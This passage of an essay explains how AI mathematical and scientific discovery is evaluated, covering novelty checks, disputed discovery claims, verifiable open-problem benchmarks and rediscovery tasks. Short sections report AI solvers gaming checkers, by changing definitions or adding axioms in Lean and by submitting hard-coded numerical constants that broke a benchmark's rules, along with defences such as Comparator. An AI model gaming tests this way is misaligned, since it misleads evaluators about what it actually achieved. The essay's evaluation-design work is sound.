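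Liu and Zhai acknowledge that satisfying the axioms doesn't guarantee that a system judges novelty well. The axioms are minimum requirements, which is why it matters that no system met all of them.

### How many of the survivors are new

Someone who uses a novelty check wants to know how likely a proposal that passes is to be new. That depends on the check's catch rate and false-alarm rate, and also on what share of the proposals were new to begin with.

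Suppose she gives ClaimNov 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are novel. With a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it passes 98 or 99 of those. With a catch rate of 97%, it also passes 27 of the 900 old ones. So about 78% of the proposals that pass are novel. If only 10 of the 1,000 are novel, nearly all of them pass, but so do about 30 old ones, and the novel share of the survivors is about 25%. In general, if p is the share of proposals that are novel, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of survivors that are novel is

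p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

When novel proposals are rare, the answer depends heavily on c, and 97% is probably too high. The disguises came with pools of at most 20 papers. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers for a sample of 160 disguises, the number ClaimNov caught fell from 154 to 141. Most of the drop was among the heaviest disguises.

ClaimNov did far worse on unintentional copies. Among the 3,000 generated follow-ups, a model reading the nearest earlier papers found many that seemed to repeat one of them. ClaimNov rejected only 72 of the 407 it was tested on. The labels are noisy, since human annotators agreed that the idea had been done in only 9 of the 15 cases they examined. But the noise doesn't explain the low rejection rate, because a version of ClaimNov that always retrieved ten claims rejected only one of those 9.

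| Old proposals used to estimate the catch rate | Catch rate | Novel share of survivors if 10% start out novel | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised papers, pools of up to 20 | 97% | 78% | 25% |
| Disguised papers, pools of about 200 | 88% | 48% | 8% |
| Generated ideas that seemed to repeat a paper | 18% | 12% | 1% |

In the bottom row, the check raises the share of novel proposals only from 10% to 12%. All three rows use the false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which is also uncertain. Human annotators who read a sample of the later-realised ideas estimated that only about 60% were really new relative to the pool.

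Every row also assumes that the earlier paper is in the pool. When the originals were removed, ClaimNov passed 362 of the 380 disguised copies as novel. This counted as a success in the test because nothing left in the pool had anticipated them, but it would be a failure for a user whose search had missed the original. If her pool contains the right paper four times out of five, the catch rate on the easiest kind of copy drops from 97% to about 78%. If 10% of proposals were novel at the start, only a third of those that passed would be novel.

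### When the record was incomplete

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The problems came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom marks each one as open or solved. Researchers now often use the site to test AI systems. Weil deleted his post after Bloom objected that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the problems.

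The answers were correct, and finding them was useful, but it was a mistake to treat Bloom's list as the whole of prior art. A patent examiner would not have accepted Bloom's unfamiliarity with a result as evidence that it was new. In 1986 the court rejected the argument that a thesis on a library shelf in Germany was too obscure to count as prior art.

With this danger in mind, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Their paper, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, reports progress on 13, after mathematicians checked the answers for both correctness and novelty. Eight of the solutions were already in the literature. The other five seemed to be new, though the search could have missed earlier solutions. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because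 they were hard. An "open" label therefore doesn't show that anyone had tried and failed to solve a problem, which is the kind of evidence courts look for under section 103.

Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi found a similar problem in AI research. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), they gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models. Earlier studies had asked experts how novel such ideas seemed, but Gupta and Pruthi asked theirs to look for the source. The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, and the original papers' authors confirmed the matches. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at finding them because the documents copied ideas rather than wording.

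That suggests a rough starting point for the base-rate calculation, at least for proposals of this kind. The model that checked Liu and colleagues' 3,000 generated ideas for repeats matched 28% to an earlier paper, close to Gupta and Pruthi's 24%, although the methods differ. If about a quarter of generated proposals are copies, most proposals that pass even a weak check will not be copies. But ClaimNov rejected only 2.9% of the 3,000 ideas, so it would have left most of the copies in.

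### The enzyme and the unpublished dissertation

The people in these cases could settle what was already known by pointing to a paper. A dispute in September 2026 was harder to settle because much of the earlier work was unpublished.

On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's model had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery, described by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, is an unusual family of reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) in large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme sits next to a long row of repeated DNA units, a pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Nobody has yet shown what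 the new system does.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for years. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he came across the enzymes in 2022, and in 2023 a company he advised filed for a patent that included them. He said his group had identified the repeats more than a year before the announcement. They had not published, but they had used Claude throughout, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper on the system with it.

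Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

Some of this dispute goes away once the parties say which claim they mean. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the repeats beside it as part of a system. Whether that finding was new depends on the definition of prior art. If prior art is what the public could have read by 23 September, the finding may well be new. An unpublished dissertation wouldn't count against it, and the patent filing would count only if it described the repeats as well as the enzyme. If prior art includes what anyone knew, the finding was not new, assuming Mestre's account is right. In Boden's terms,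 it would not be historically creative, because somebody had already had the idea. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the newspaper that he and others had discussed these systems with Mestre for years.

A person setting a task has to choose between these definitions, and public availability is usually the only one she can apply, because she can search a library but not everyone's unpublished notes. She will therefore sometimes count a result as new when several people already knew it.

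### What the system contributed

Neither definition of novelty establishes where the finding came from. Claude could have worked it out from the DNA unaided even if Mestre had found it first, and it could have relied on his drafts even if the public had never seen them. American patent law also separates these questions. Under Section 103, the way someone made an invention can't count against it, while separate rules cover applicants who got the invention from someone else.

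In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch gives an example of knowledge hidden in the input. He imagines a researcher using an evolutionary algorithm to make a robot walk. The robot eventually walks, but the researcher chose its legs, wrote the routines that the computer varied, and kept adjusting the set-up until it worked. She may have unknowingly supplied most of the knowledge of how to walk.

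In the enzyme case, knowledge could have entered at several points. Anthropic's scientists chose reverse transcriptases and gave the agents, separate running copies of Claude, five examples to start from. They asked for "interesting new examples", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents then searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed the repeats and filed a report, and human biologists took over. Claude also brought what it had learned in training, which included a great deal of published work on CRISPR and its discovery.

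Yoon and colleagues point to records of the agents' work, in which Claude appears to spot the repeats by reading the raw sequence. They also identified signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is better evidence than the output alone, because it shows how Claude could have made the discovery without drawing on Mestre's drafts. It can't show why that agent reported this particular oddity, which may have depended on something in its training.

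Mestre later told CNN, in emails that Scripps News quotes, that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He now thought it more plausible that the search had involved more human direction and prior knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests, an explanation that doesn't require a leak.

Someone could give the same instructions and data to a model whose training ended before Mestre's group first told Claude about the repeats. If that model also found the system, Mestre's drafts were not necessary for finding it. A failure would be harder to interpret, since an older model might be less capable. To test Mestre's other explanation, the scientists could replace the five examples with less suggestive ones and see whether the agents still reached the same result.

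The same questions came up again within weeks. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), relaying a report in Science, describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude to look for vaults, hollow protein particles of unknown purpose, in bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Claude helped search a database of 15 billion proteins for candidates, and the researchers made some of them in the laboratory. According to Anthropic, seven formed vault-like particles.

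Edward Marcotte, a biologist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search results, because earlier work had already found hints of vault proteins in these organisms. He thought the real advance was the laboratory evidence that the particles form. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults in 1986 and had recently joined the project as an adviser, found the result exciting but couldn't say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money. That division matters to someone who set the task to find out what Claude can discover, but not to someone who only wants to know whether bacteria can make vaults.

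## Setting tasks whose answers a machine can check

Some answers, like the factors of 8,051, are harder to find than to check. This difference in difficulty is called the *generator–verifier gap*.

Computer scientists study this gap through a class of yes-or-no questions called *NP*. A question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The number 83 is a certificate for "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 100?", and the proof itself is a certificate for "Does this statement have a proof of at most a million symbols?"

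The definition doesn't require the certificate to be hard to find. Questions that a computer can answer quickly without help form a class called P, and all of them are also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. If they are wrong, certificates that are quick to check are also quick to find in theory, though the search might still be too slow in practice.

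The definition of NP also requires a certificate only when the answer is "yes". If the setter asks for an object that doesn't exist, the solver can search indefinitely without learning that the task is impossible. And because NP describes how the work grows as questions get longer, the setter can't use it to judge how hard any particular open problem is.

### Three ways to set the task

The simplest task is to produce an object with stated properties. A Latin square of order 10 is a ten-by-ten grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible pairs of symbols exactly once. Nobody knows whether three Latin squares of order 10 can all be orthogonal to one another. A program can check a proposed trio by reading its 60 rows and columns and the 100 pairs produced by each two squares.

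A setter can also ask for a better score than the best on record. For example, the task might be to write seven rows of six whole numbers, each row starting at 0 and increasing, so that every difference between two numbers in the same row is unique across the array. The solver tries to make the largest number in the array as small as possible. The published record is 112, so a solver has to reach 111 or less. Each row has 15 differences, so the array needs 105 different values, and the largest number can't be below 105.

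Both examples come from HorizonMath, a benchmark that Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*.

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, which neither design can handle. For these, the setter can write the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and ask for a proof in the same language. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof against the rules of logic. The solver may prove the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture still makes a fair task. (A few conjectures may be impossible to settle either way from Lean's axioms.)

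In all three designs, the answer is new because the setter picked a question nobody had answered. The setter can be wrong about that, as people were about some Erdős problems they thought were open but that already had solutions in the literature.

### Checking a cap set

There are 3^8, or 6,561, vectors of length eight whose entries are 0, 1 or 2. Adding two of them means adding the entries in each position and subtracting 3 whenever the total reaches 3. A *cap set* is a collection of these vectors in which no three different vectors add up to all zeros, and the task is to find a large one. The card game Set uses the four-dimensional version. Each of its 81 cards is a vector, and the largest collection without a "set" has 20 cards.

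For any two different vectors, exactly one third vector brings the total to zero. Where the two have the same entry, the third has that entry as well. Where they differ, it has the remaining symbol. So the partner of 01201201 and 11021022 is 21111110. A checker can use this rule as follows:

1. Confirm that every vector has eight entries, each of them 0, 1 or 2.
2. Confirm that no vector appears twice.
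3. For each pair of vectors, work out the third, and reject the collection if it contains that vector.
4. If no pair fails, return the number of vectors.

For a collection of 512, step 3 covers 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, which takes a computer a moment. Trying every collection of that size would mean going through about 10^779 of them, according to *X-evolve* (2025), a paper about a program that searches for cap sets.

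Step 2 is necessary because the rule about sums applies only to *different* vectors. Without this step, a program that ignored repeats in step 3 would accept one vector copied a thousand times and report a new record.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, and their table of results lists the previous best as 496. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical paper on the result, confirms both figures.

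*Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) lists the best known sizes as of 8 November 2026, when the record in eight dimensions was still 512. Holden improved two other records, from 1,082 to 1,104 in nine dimensions and from 5,504 to 5,744 in eleven. He proved that both collections are cap sets and also ran the pair check, which covers about 16.5 million pairs for the larger one. Mathematicians know the maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. The checker can confirm that a set of 512 points is a cap set, but it can't rule out a cap set of 513.

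### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's program, FunSearch, starts from two pieces of code that a person writes. One is the checker, which returns the size of a cap set and rejects anything else. The other is a *skeleton* that goes through the vectors in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a forbidden trio. The skeleton can produce only cap sets, so FunSearch searches for a priority rule that produces a large one.

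FunSearch prompts a language model to write a new rule after showing it two earlier ones, the better one last. It runs the new rule, stores it with its score, and usually picks high-scoring rules for the next prompt. To keep the search from settling too early on one idea, it keeps several separate populations of rules and periodically replaces the worst half of the populations with copies of good rules from the others. The published results took about a million requests to the model.

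The search works because the score distinguishes better rules from worse ones even before any of them sets a record. A rule that yields 480 vectors is more promising than one that yields 450, so the search can build on the better rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought theorem proving was outside FunSearch's scope because it's unclear how to score an unfinished proof.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, extended the method from single functions to whole programs. It found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with fewer multiplications, and it improved a bound on how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues later tried it on 67 mathematical problems. Wang and colleagues report that it rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. The exponent of matrix multiplication measures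 how the work grows with the size of the matrices. In August 2026 researchers used AlphaEvolve for the last step in lowering a bound on this exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

Some of the later gains are tiny. The largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly C^n vectors when n is large. FunSearch had also raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202, and *X-evolve* raised it to 2.2203, using a set of more than a million vectors. The best upper bound that Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite is 2.756, so most of the gap between the bounds remains.

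DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus applied evolutionary search to proofs. It works on *sketches*, which are Lean files with some steps missing. Because nothing measures how close a sketch is to a proof, language models rank the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the search favours the highly ranked ones. These rankings only guide the search, and Lean still checks the finished proof.

That apparatus may not be necessary. AlphaProof Nexus settled 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave the same conjectures to general-purpose models with a command line, a text editor and a readout of their remaining budget, and the best one settled 147 at a similar cost per solution. That model was about three months newer than the one in AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simpler method.

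### Four benchmarks of open problems

HorizonMath appeared in March 2026 with 101 problems and now has 113. Ten of these already have solutions and serve for calibration. Besides constructions and records, it contains many *closed-form* problems, in which a computer can calculate a number to many digits but nobody has a formula for it. The solver must give a formula from a permitted set of functions that matches the number to as many as 20 digits.

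The other three come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. FrontierMath Open Problems contains questions that working mathematicians proposed, each with its own verification program. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that an editorial board sorts them into four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". To qualify for the lowest tier, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

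OEIS Open takes its conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and uses Lean statements that the AlphaProof Nexus team prepared. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom judged to be among the hardest and most interesting of the 652 open problems on his website.

| Benchmark | Who chose the problems | Check | Budget per problem | Best result |
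|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath (113) | AI agents drew up a list; experts narrowed it | Match a number, beat a record or have the required properties | One attempt | 13, including 6 previously unsolved |
| FrontierMath Open Problems (50) | Mathematicians proposed them; three editors reviewed them | A separate program for each | Four runs of a million output tokens | No percentage score |
| OEIS Open (492) | Gemini picked 500 of 2,649; eight dropped out | Lean | $50 | 147 |
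| OEIS Open Lite (100) | Random sample of the 492 | Lean | $200 | 44 |
| FrontierMath Erdős (68) | Bloom | Lean | $300 and 72 hours | 2 |

These scores depend heavily on the choice of problems. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of the 100 conjectures in OEIS Open Lite with $200 for each, but it settled none of Bloom's 68 problems with $300 for each. Gemini selected the OEIS conjectures and had been told to avoid famous open problems, while Bloom looked for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

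FrontierMath Open Problems has no percentage score because Epoch AI retires a problem once someone solves it. In August 2026 Epoch provisionally credited AI with solving one of the best-known problems, which was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A program can confirm that property by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but this check doesn't show who had the idea. The solution came from three people working with Claude, and Epoch said it would revise the credit if it found that the people had contributed significantly to the main ideas.

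Another of its problems, about a highly symmetrical object called the Mathieu group M₂₃, was solved by a team who said they couldn't draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the AI's. Epoch first credited the humans. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was instrumental but didn't work autonomously.

### Why announced successes give no success rate

If a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems, the model may have tried only those ten, a success rate of 100%, or ten thousand, a rate of 0.1%. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint about this from a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also noted that announcements often leave out the cost, the number of attempts and the help that mathematicians gave.

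Adamczewski and Bloom fixed all of these in advance. Five models each tried all 68 conjectures once, without human help. GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%), and the others settled none. The researchers had at first calculated Astra's spending using another model's prices, which gave it nearly twice the intended budget. Once they knew the real prices, they removed a third success because it had cost $405.

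They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts, including the original run, it settled five:

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
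| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of the 20 attempts in this table, but the table leaves out 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures, all of which failed. Including those lowers the success rate to about 7%. Even that rate is a poor guide to a typical attempt, because the budgets varied and some problems got more attempts than others.

The costs change in the same way. The fixed-budget run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution, and that one of the successes cost only $47.

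Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Solving a quarter of a list fixed in August is good evidence of progress, but the total isn't any system's success rate, because it combines solutions from different groups and doesn't count their failed attempts. In June, Epoch also made failures harder to count on its other benchmark, the Open Problems, when it stopped displaying unsuccessful AI attempts.

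### When the checker is wrong

A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two of its Open Problems because their verifiers were too likely to miss correct solutions. One problem asked for a surface with unusually many singularities, points where the surface isn't smooth. The other asked for an algorithm that recognises knots one can untie by letting the string pass through itself once.

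Correct solutions that the verifier rejects are hard to notice because they look like any other failure. The setter can look for them by running the verifier on problems whose solutions she already has, as Epoch does with solved variants of its open problems. She can also run a second checker and investigate every disagreement, as Adamczewski did for the 147 OEIS proofs. The second checker, Comparator, rejected proofs of five conjectures with defective Lean statements but accepted two other proofs that the first checker had rejected after running out of resources, which brought the total to 144.

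Lean can also miss correct answers because it accepts only complete formal proofs. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the written proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. A model on a budget of $300 could find an argument like that and still score zero. Adding the missing theorems to Lean's library would help, but Epoch AI notes that nobody can predict which ones an unknown solution will need. This is one reason Epoch AI didn't use Lean in the Open Problems.

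A solver that can tamper with the checking may get a wrong answer accepted. A program might change a definition to make the conjecture trivial, or add the conjecture as an axiom. To prevent this, Comparator compiles the submission in isolation, compares its statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and has the kernel check the whole proof again. The setter still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation, but not the solver.

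### When the statement is wrong

A perfect checker is no help if the formal statement doesn't express what the setter meant. One of Bloom's 68 problems is the Erdős–Straus conjecture. For every whole number n above 2, it claims, there are three different positive whole numbers x, y and z with

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

For n = 5, the numbers 2, 4 and 20 work because 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose a careless translator wrote the conjecture in Lean using Lean's whole-number division, which discards the remainder. Then 4/n would be 0 for every n above 4, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 would also be 0, so x = 2, y = 3, z = 4 would satisfy the equation. For the two remaining cases, n = 3 and n = 4, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 would work. Lean would accept a proof a few lines long, but the real conjecture would remain open.

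A very short proof of a famous conjecture is an obvious sign that the formal statement may be wrong. The setter can try small cases to catch this error before anyone attempts the problem. With n = 5, the formal statement accepts 2, 3 and 4, although 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1. Using fractions fixes this. For subtler errors, someone who knows the subject has to read the statement, as Bloom did for the 18 statements that Epoch had to translate with AI.

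Sometimes the original wording of a problem is ambiguous. Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several definitions. AlphaProof Nexus disproved one part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. A checker could confirm both results, but mathematicians have to judge which definition Erdős intended.

### Trivial answers and uninteresting ones

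Even when the task statement matches what the setter meant, an answer may satisfy it in a way she didn't want. One HorizonMath problem is to find a formula for a quantity that is about 1.77425. The formula may use fractions, and a fraction with enough digits can match any number to 20 places. Writing down the decimal expansion would therefore pass the numerical test without providing any new information.

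Wang and colleagues therefore forbid hard-coded constants and numerical shortcuts, and have a language model inspect each answer for them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a coding tool, solved 10 of the 113 problems under these rules. Another 50 of its answers matched the target numbers but broke the rules, so it would have scored 60 on the numerical test alone. Part of this "automatic" check depends on a model's judgment, and the researchers acknowledge that the inspection can miss loopholes or reject unusual but legitimate formulas. For the 1.77425 problem, two models found an acceptable formula backed by a short derivation.

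A correct, honest answer can still be of little interest. About 47% of the OEIS conjectures concern sequences whose entries list no references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. Solving these conjectures shows that a model can prove results that aren't in the literature, but the results may be missing only because nobody had tried to prove them.

The best remedy is to have experts choose the problems beforehand and look for evidence that others tried and failed. Experts can still misjudge how notable a problem is. The first Open Problem that AI solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Will Brian, one of the mathematicians who posed it, had tried several times to solve it without success and planned to publish the AI's solution. In July Epoch AI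 removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough.

That may have been the right decision, but a problem often looks easier once somebody has solved it. If setters raise the standard only after a success, they will undercount what AI has achieved. Epoch reduces this risk by recording each problem's tier in advance and choosing the lower tier when in doubt.

### What a Lean proof leaves for reviewers

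In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts from the same model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

If a Lean proof passes an independent check, reviewers can stop looking for gaps in the reasoning, but they still have to read the theorem and its definitions. For example, the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether smooth three-dimensional flows governed by the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth. Under the official problem statement, a proof of any one of four results qualifies. Two say that flows with no outside force stay smooth forever, and two say that some flow, possibly with an outside force, breaks down.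 A breakdown proof that used an outside force could meet the official wording and leave open what happens without one, so reviewers need to know exactly which statement Lean checked.

It also matters who wrote that statement. In FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI fixed the statements before any model saw them, and Comparator rejects a proof of anything else. When the same company supplies the theorem and its proof, reviewers have no earlier version of the statement to check against unless someone else has formalised the problem. The Erdős problems are therefore the easiest part of the October release to assess. Epoch AI credits the release with solving many of Bloom's 68 and links to the Lean proofs.

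Formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important, and referees need time to judge both. First Proof, a project that tests AI on mathematicians' unpublished results, used 30 referees for 39 submissions in its second round, and two or three referees read each submission. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need between 1,444 and 2,166 reports. Referees can use Lean to avoid much of the work of checking correctness, but they would still have to judge novelty and exposition. The Clay institute also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it awards its prize.

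### Questions, concepts and explanations

People had to choose every problem in these benchmarks before a machine could check the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They cite Daniel Litt, a mathematician on Epoch's editorial board, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A computer can produce endless conjectures and sometimes prove them, but Lean cannot check which ones are worth proving.

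The setter must also state the problem in concepts that already exist. Epoch AI's Lean statements use definitions from the standard library, sometimes with short additions. A solver may invent a new concept on the way to a proof, but this doesn't affect the checker's verdict. In July 2026 Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques instead of developing new theory. It based this on the solutions themselves, because the scores don't show which kind of work a solution involved.

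Erdős problem 1 shows how much work can remain after a proof passes a machine's check. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works and has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this, but its proof doesn't establish how big n must be before a given fraction fails. Bloom reworked the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found a more natural way to understand it. He and Adamczewski describe his explanations of Astra's five solutions as placeholders until experts write fuller accounts.

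The cap set of 512 went through a similar process. FunSearch produced a priority rule full of arbitrary-looking numbers. The researchers read it and found a simpler description made of four groups of 128 vectors, and noticed a resemblance to a cap set of 112 that Raymond Hill had published in 1973. Three years after they noticed this, Holden, with help from GPT-6 Astra, gave a general recipe that connects the two sets. It replaces two of the six coordinates in Hill's set with four new ones. If a set has s vectors, c of which are zero in both replaced coordinates, the new set has 4(s + c) vectors. Hill's set has 112 vectors, 16 of which are zero in both coordinates, so the new set has 4 × (112 + 16) = 512. The checker gives this construction the same score as FunSearch's original rule.

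## Scoring against a discovery withheld from the system

A short program can't check most scientific discoveries the way it can check a factorization, by multiplying the two factors. But if scientists have since settled a question, an examiner can ask it of a system that hasn't seen their papers and compare the system's answer with what they found. For example, the question might be whether a strange measurement of a planet's atmosphere came from a bad assumption in the analysis.

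In a *rediscovery task*, the examiner scores a system on whether it reproduces a discovery she has withheld from it. Her reference answer set can be a single published paper, because the answer only has to be new to the system.

Herbert Simon and three colleagues built an early example, a program called BACON. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how it rediscovered known laws by looking for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. To find Kepler's third law of planetary motion, the program starts with each planet's distance D from the Sun and its orbital period P. D and P rise together, so it tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. For Jupiter, in units of Earth's distance and Earth years, it is 5.20³/11.86², or 1.00.

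The program BACON had only the numbers its makers gave it, so nobody had to hide Kepler's law from it. But its makers chose which columns of numbers to supply, and that choice was part of the work of discovery. King thinks BACON mattered because it broke part of discovery into explicit steps, not because of the laws it found.

Hiding an answer from a language model is much harder, since the model has read a large share of everything people have published. An examiner who wants to try has to do roughly five things:

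1. Choose a discovery, or a set of them.
2. Freeze the material the system may use at a date before the discovery became public.
3. Remove traces of the answer from that material.
4. Collect the system's proposals, and allow no changes once anyone has compared them with the answer.
5. Have a judge who doesn't know which system wrote a proposal decide whether it matches.

In a *temporal holdout*, the system gets only material from before a set date, and the examiner scores it on what people published afterwards.

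MOOSE-Chem, a system for chemistry, and ResearchBench, a benchmark covering twelve disciplines, are earlier tests of rediscovery. Both split a published paper into a background, one or more inspirations from other work, and the hypothesis that results from combining them. The system being tested gets the background and has to find the inspirations and work out the hypothesis. *MOOSE-Star* (Yang and Bing, 2026) illustrates the split with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, where the background was an existing kind of layered model and the inspiration was the chain rule from calculus.

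The person who writes the background given to the system usually has the finished paper in front of them. They will describe the problem that the paper solved, out of all the problems the field had at the time.

### Recovering a paper from its reading list

In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave models only the titles and abstracts of the works that a paper cites, leaving out any not published before the paper itself. The papers were recent and came from the ICML conference and five journals in the Nature family. The models saw the cited works under labels such as "ref-001" and proposed five hypotheses for each paper. Other language models then served as *model judges*, which score outputs in place of a person. They compared each hypothesis with the real paper's title and abstract and gave a yes or no on whether they matched. The match rate is the share of hypotheses that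 got a yes.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 643 papers. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average match rate of 13.3% across the six fields, and the weakest averaged 5.9%. The researchers then had the four strongest models criticise one another's hypotheses and ran a tournament to choose five of the resulting twenty. This raised the average match rate to 36.0%.

Most of that improvement came from additional matches on papers that a single model could already recover. The share of papers with at least one match rose only from 55.1% for the best single models to 57.1% for the tournament. The tournament was at a slight disadvantage on this measure because judges skipped hypotheses that their own model had written. On papers with at least one match, roughly a quarter of the single models' hypotheses matched, compared with about three-fifths of the tournament's.

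If a paper has one central idea and the five hypotheses are distinct, at most one should match, which caps the rate at 20%. A rate of 36% therefore suggests that some of the winners repeated each other or that the judges accepted loose matches. The winners were also about twice as long as the single models' hypotheses, so the judges had more text in which to find a match. Chen and colleagues haven't yet compared the judges' decisions with people's.

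The reading list can also hint at the discovery despite the date limit, because authors compile their references after they have had their idea, and the idea affects what they cite. If a paper explains a puzzling signal from a planet by spots on its star, the list will include work on starspots. The researchers who first faced the puzzle had to search the whole literature without that hint.

### Comparing ideas with the later literature

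An examiner can avoid depending on one paper by comparing proposals with everything published in a field after the cutoff date. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a language model write 200 ideas for AI research. For half the ideas, the model could retrieve papers from before June 2023, and for the other half it got only a topic name. Jiang then used embeddings to compare the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.

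A paper counts as a match if its similarity to the idea is at least 0.96. Each paper has an impact score of

0.6c + 0.4v

where c is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a top conference and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its highest-scoring match, or zero if nothing matches.

Retrieval raised the share of ideas with a match from 42% to 81% and the average score from 0.119 to 0.297. But a model judge that read the ideas without seeing the later papers rated the two groups almost the same, at 7.40 and 7.44 out of 10.

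The median score with retrieval was 0.403. Acceptance at a top conference is worth 0.4 by itself, so a typical score probably shows little more than that one similar paper got into a top conference.

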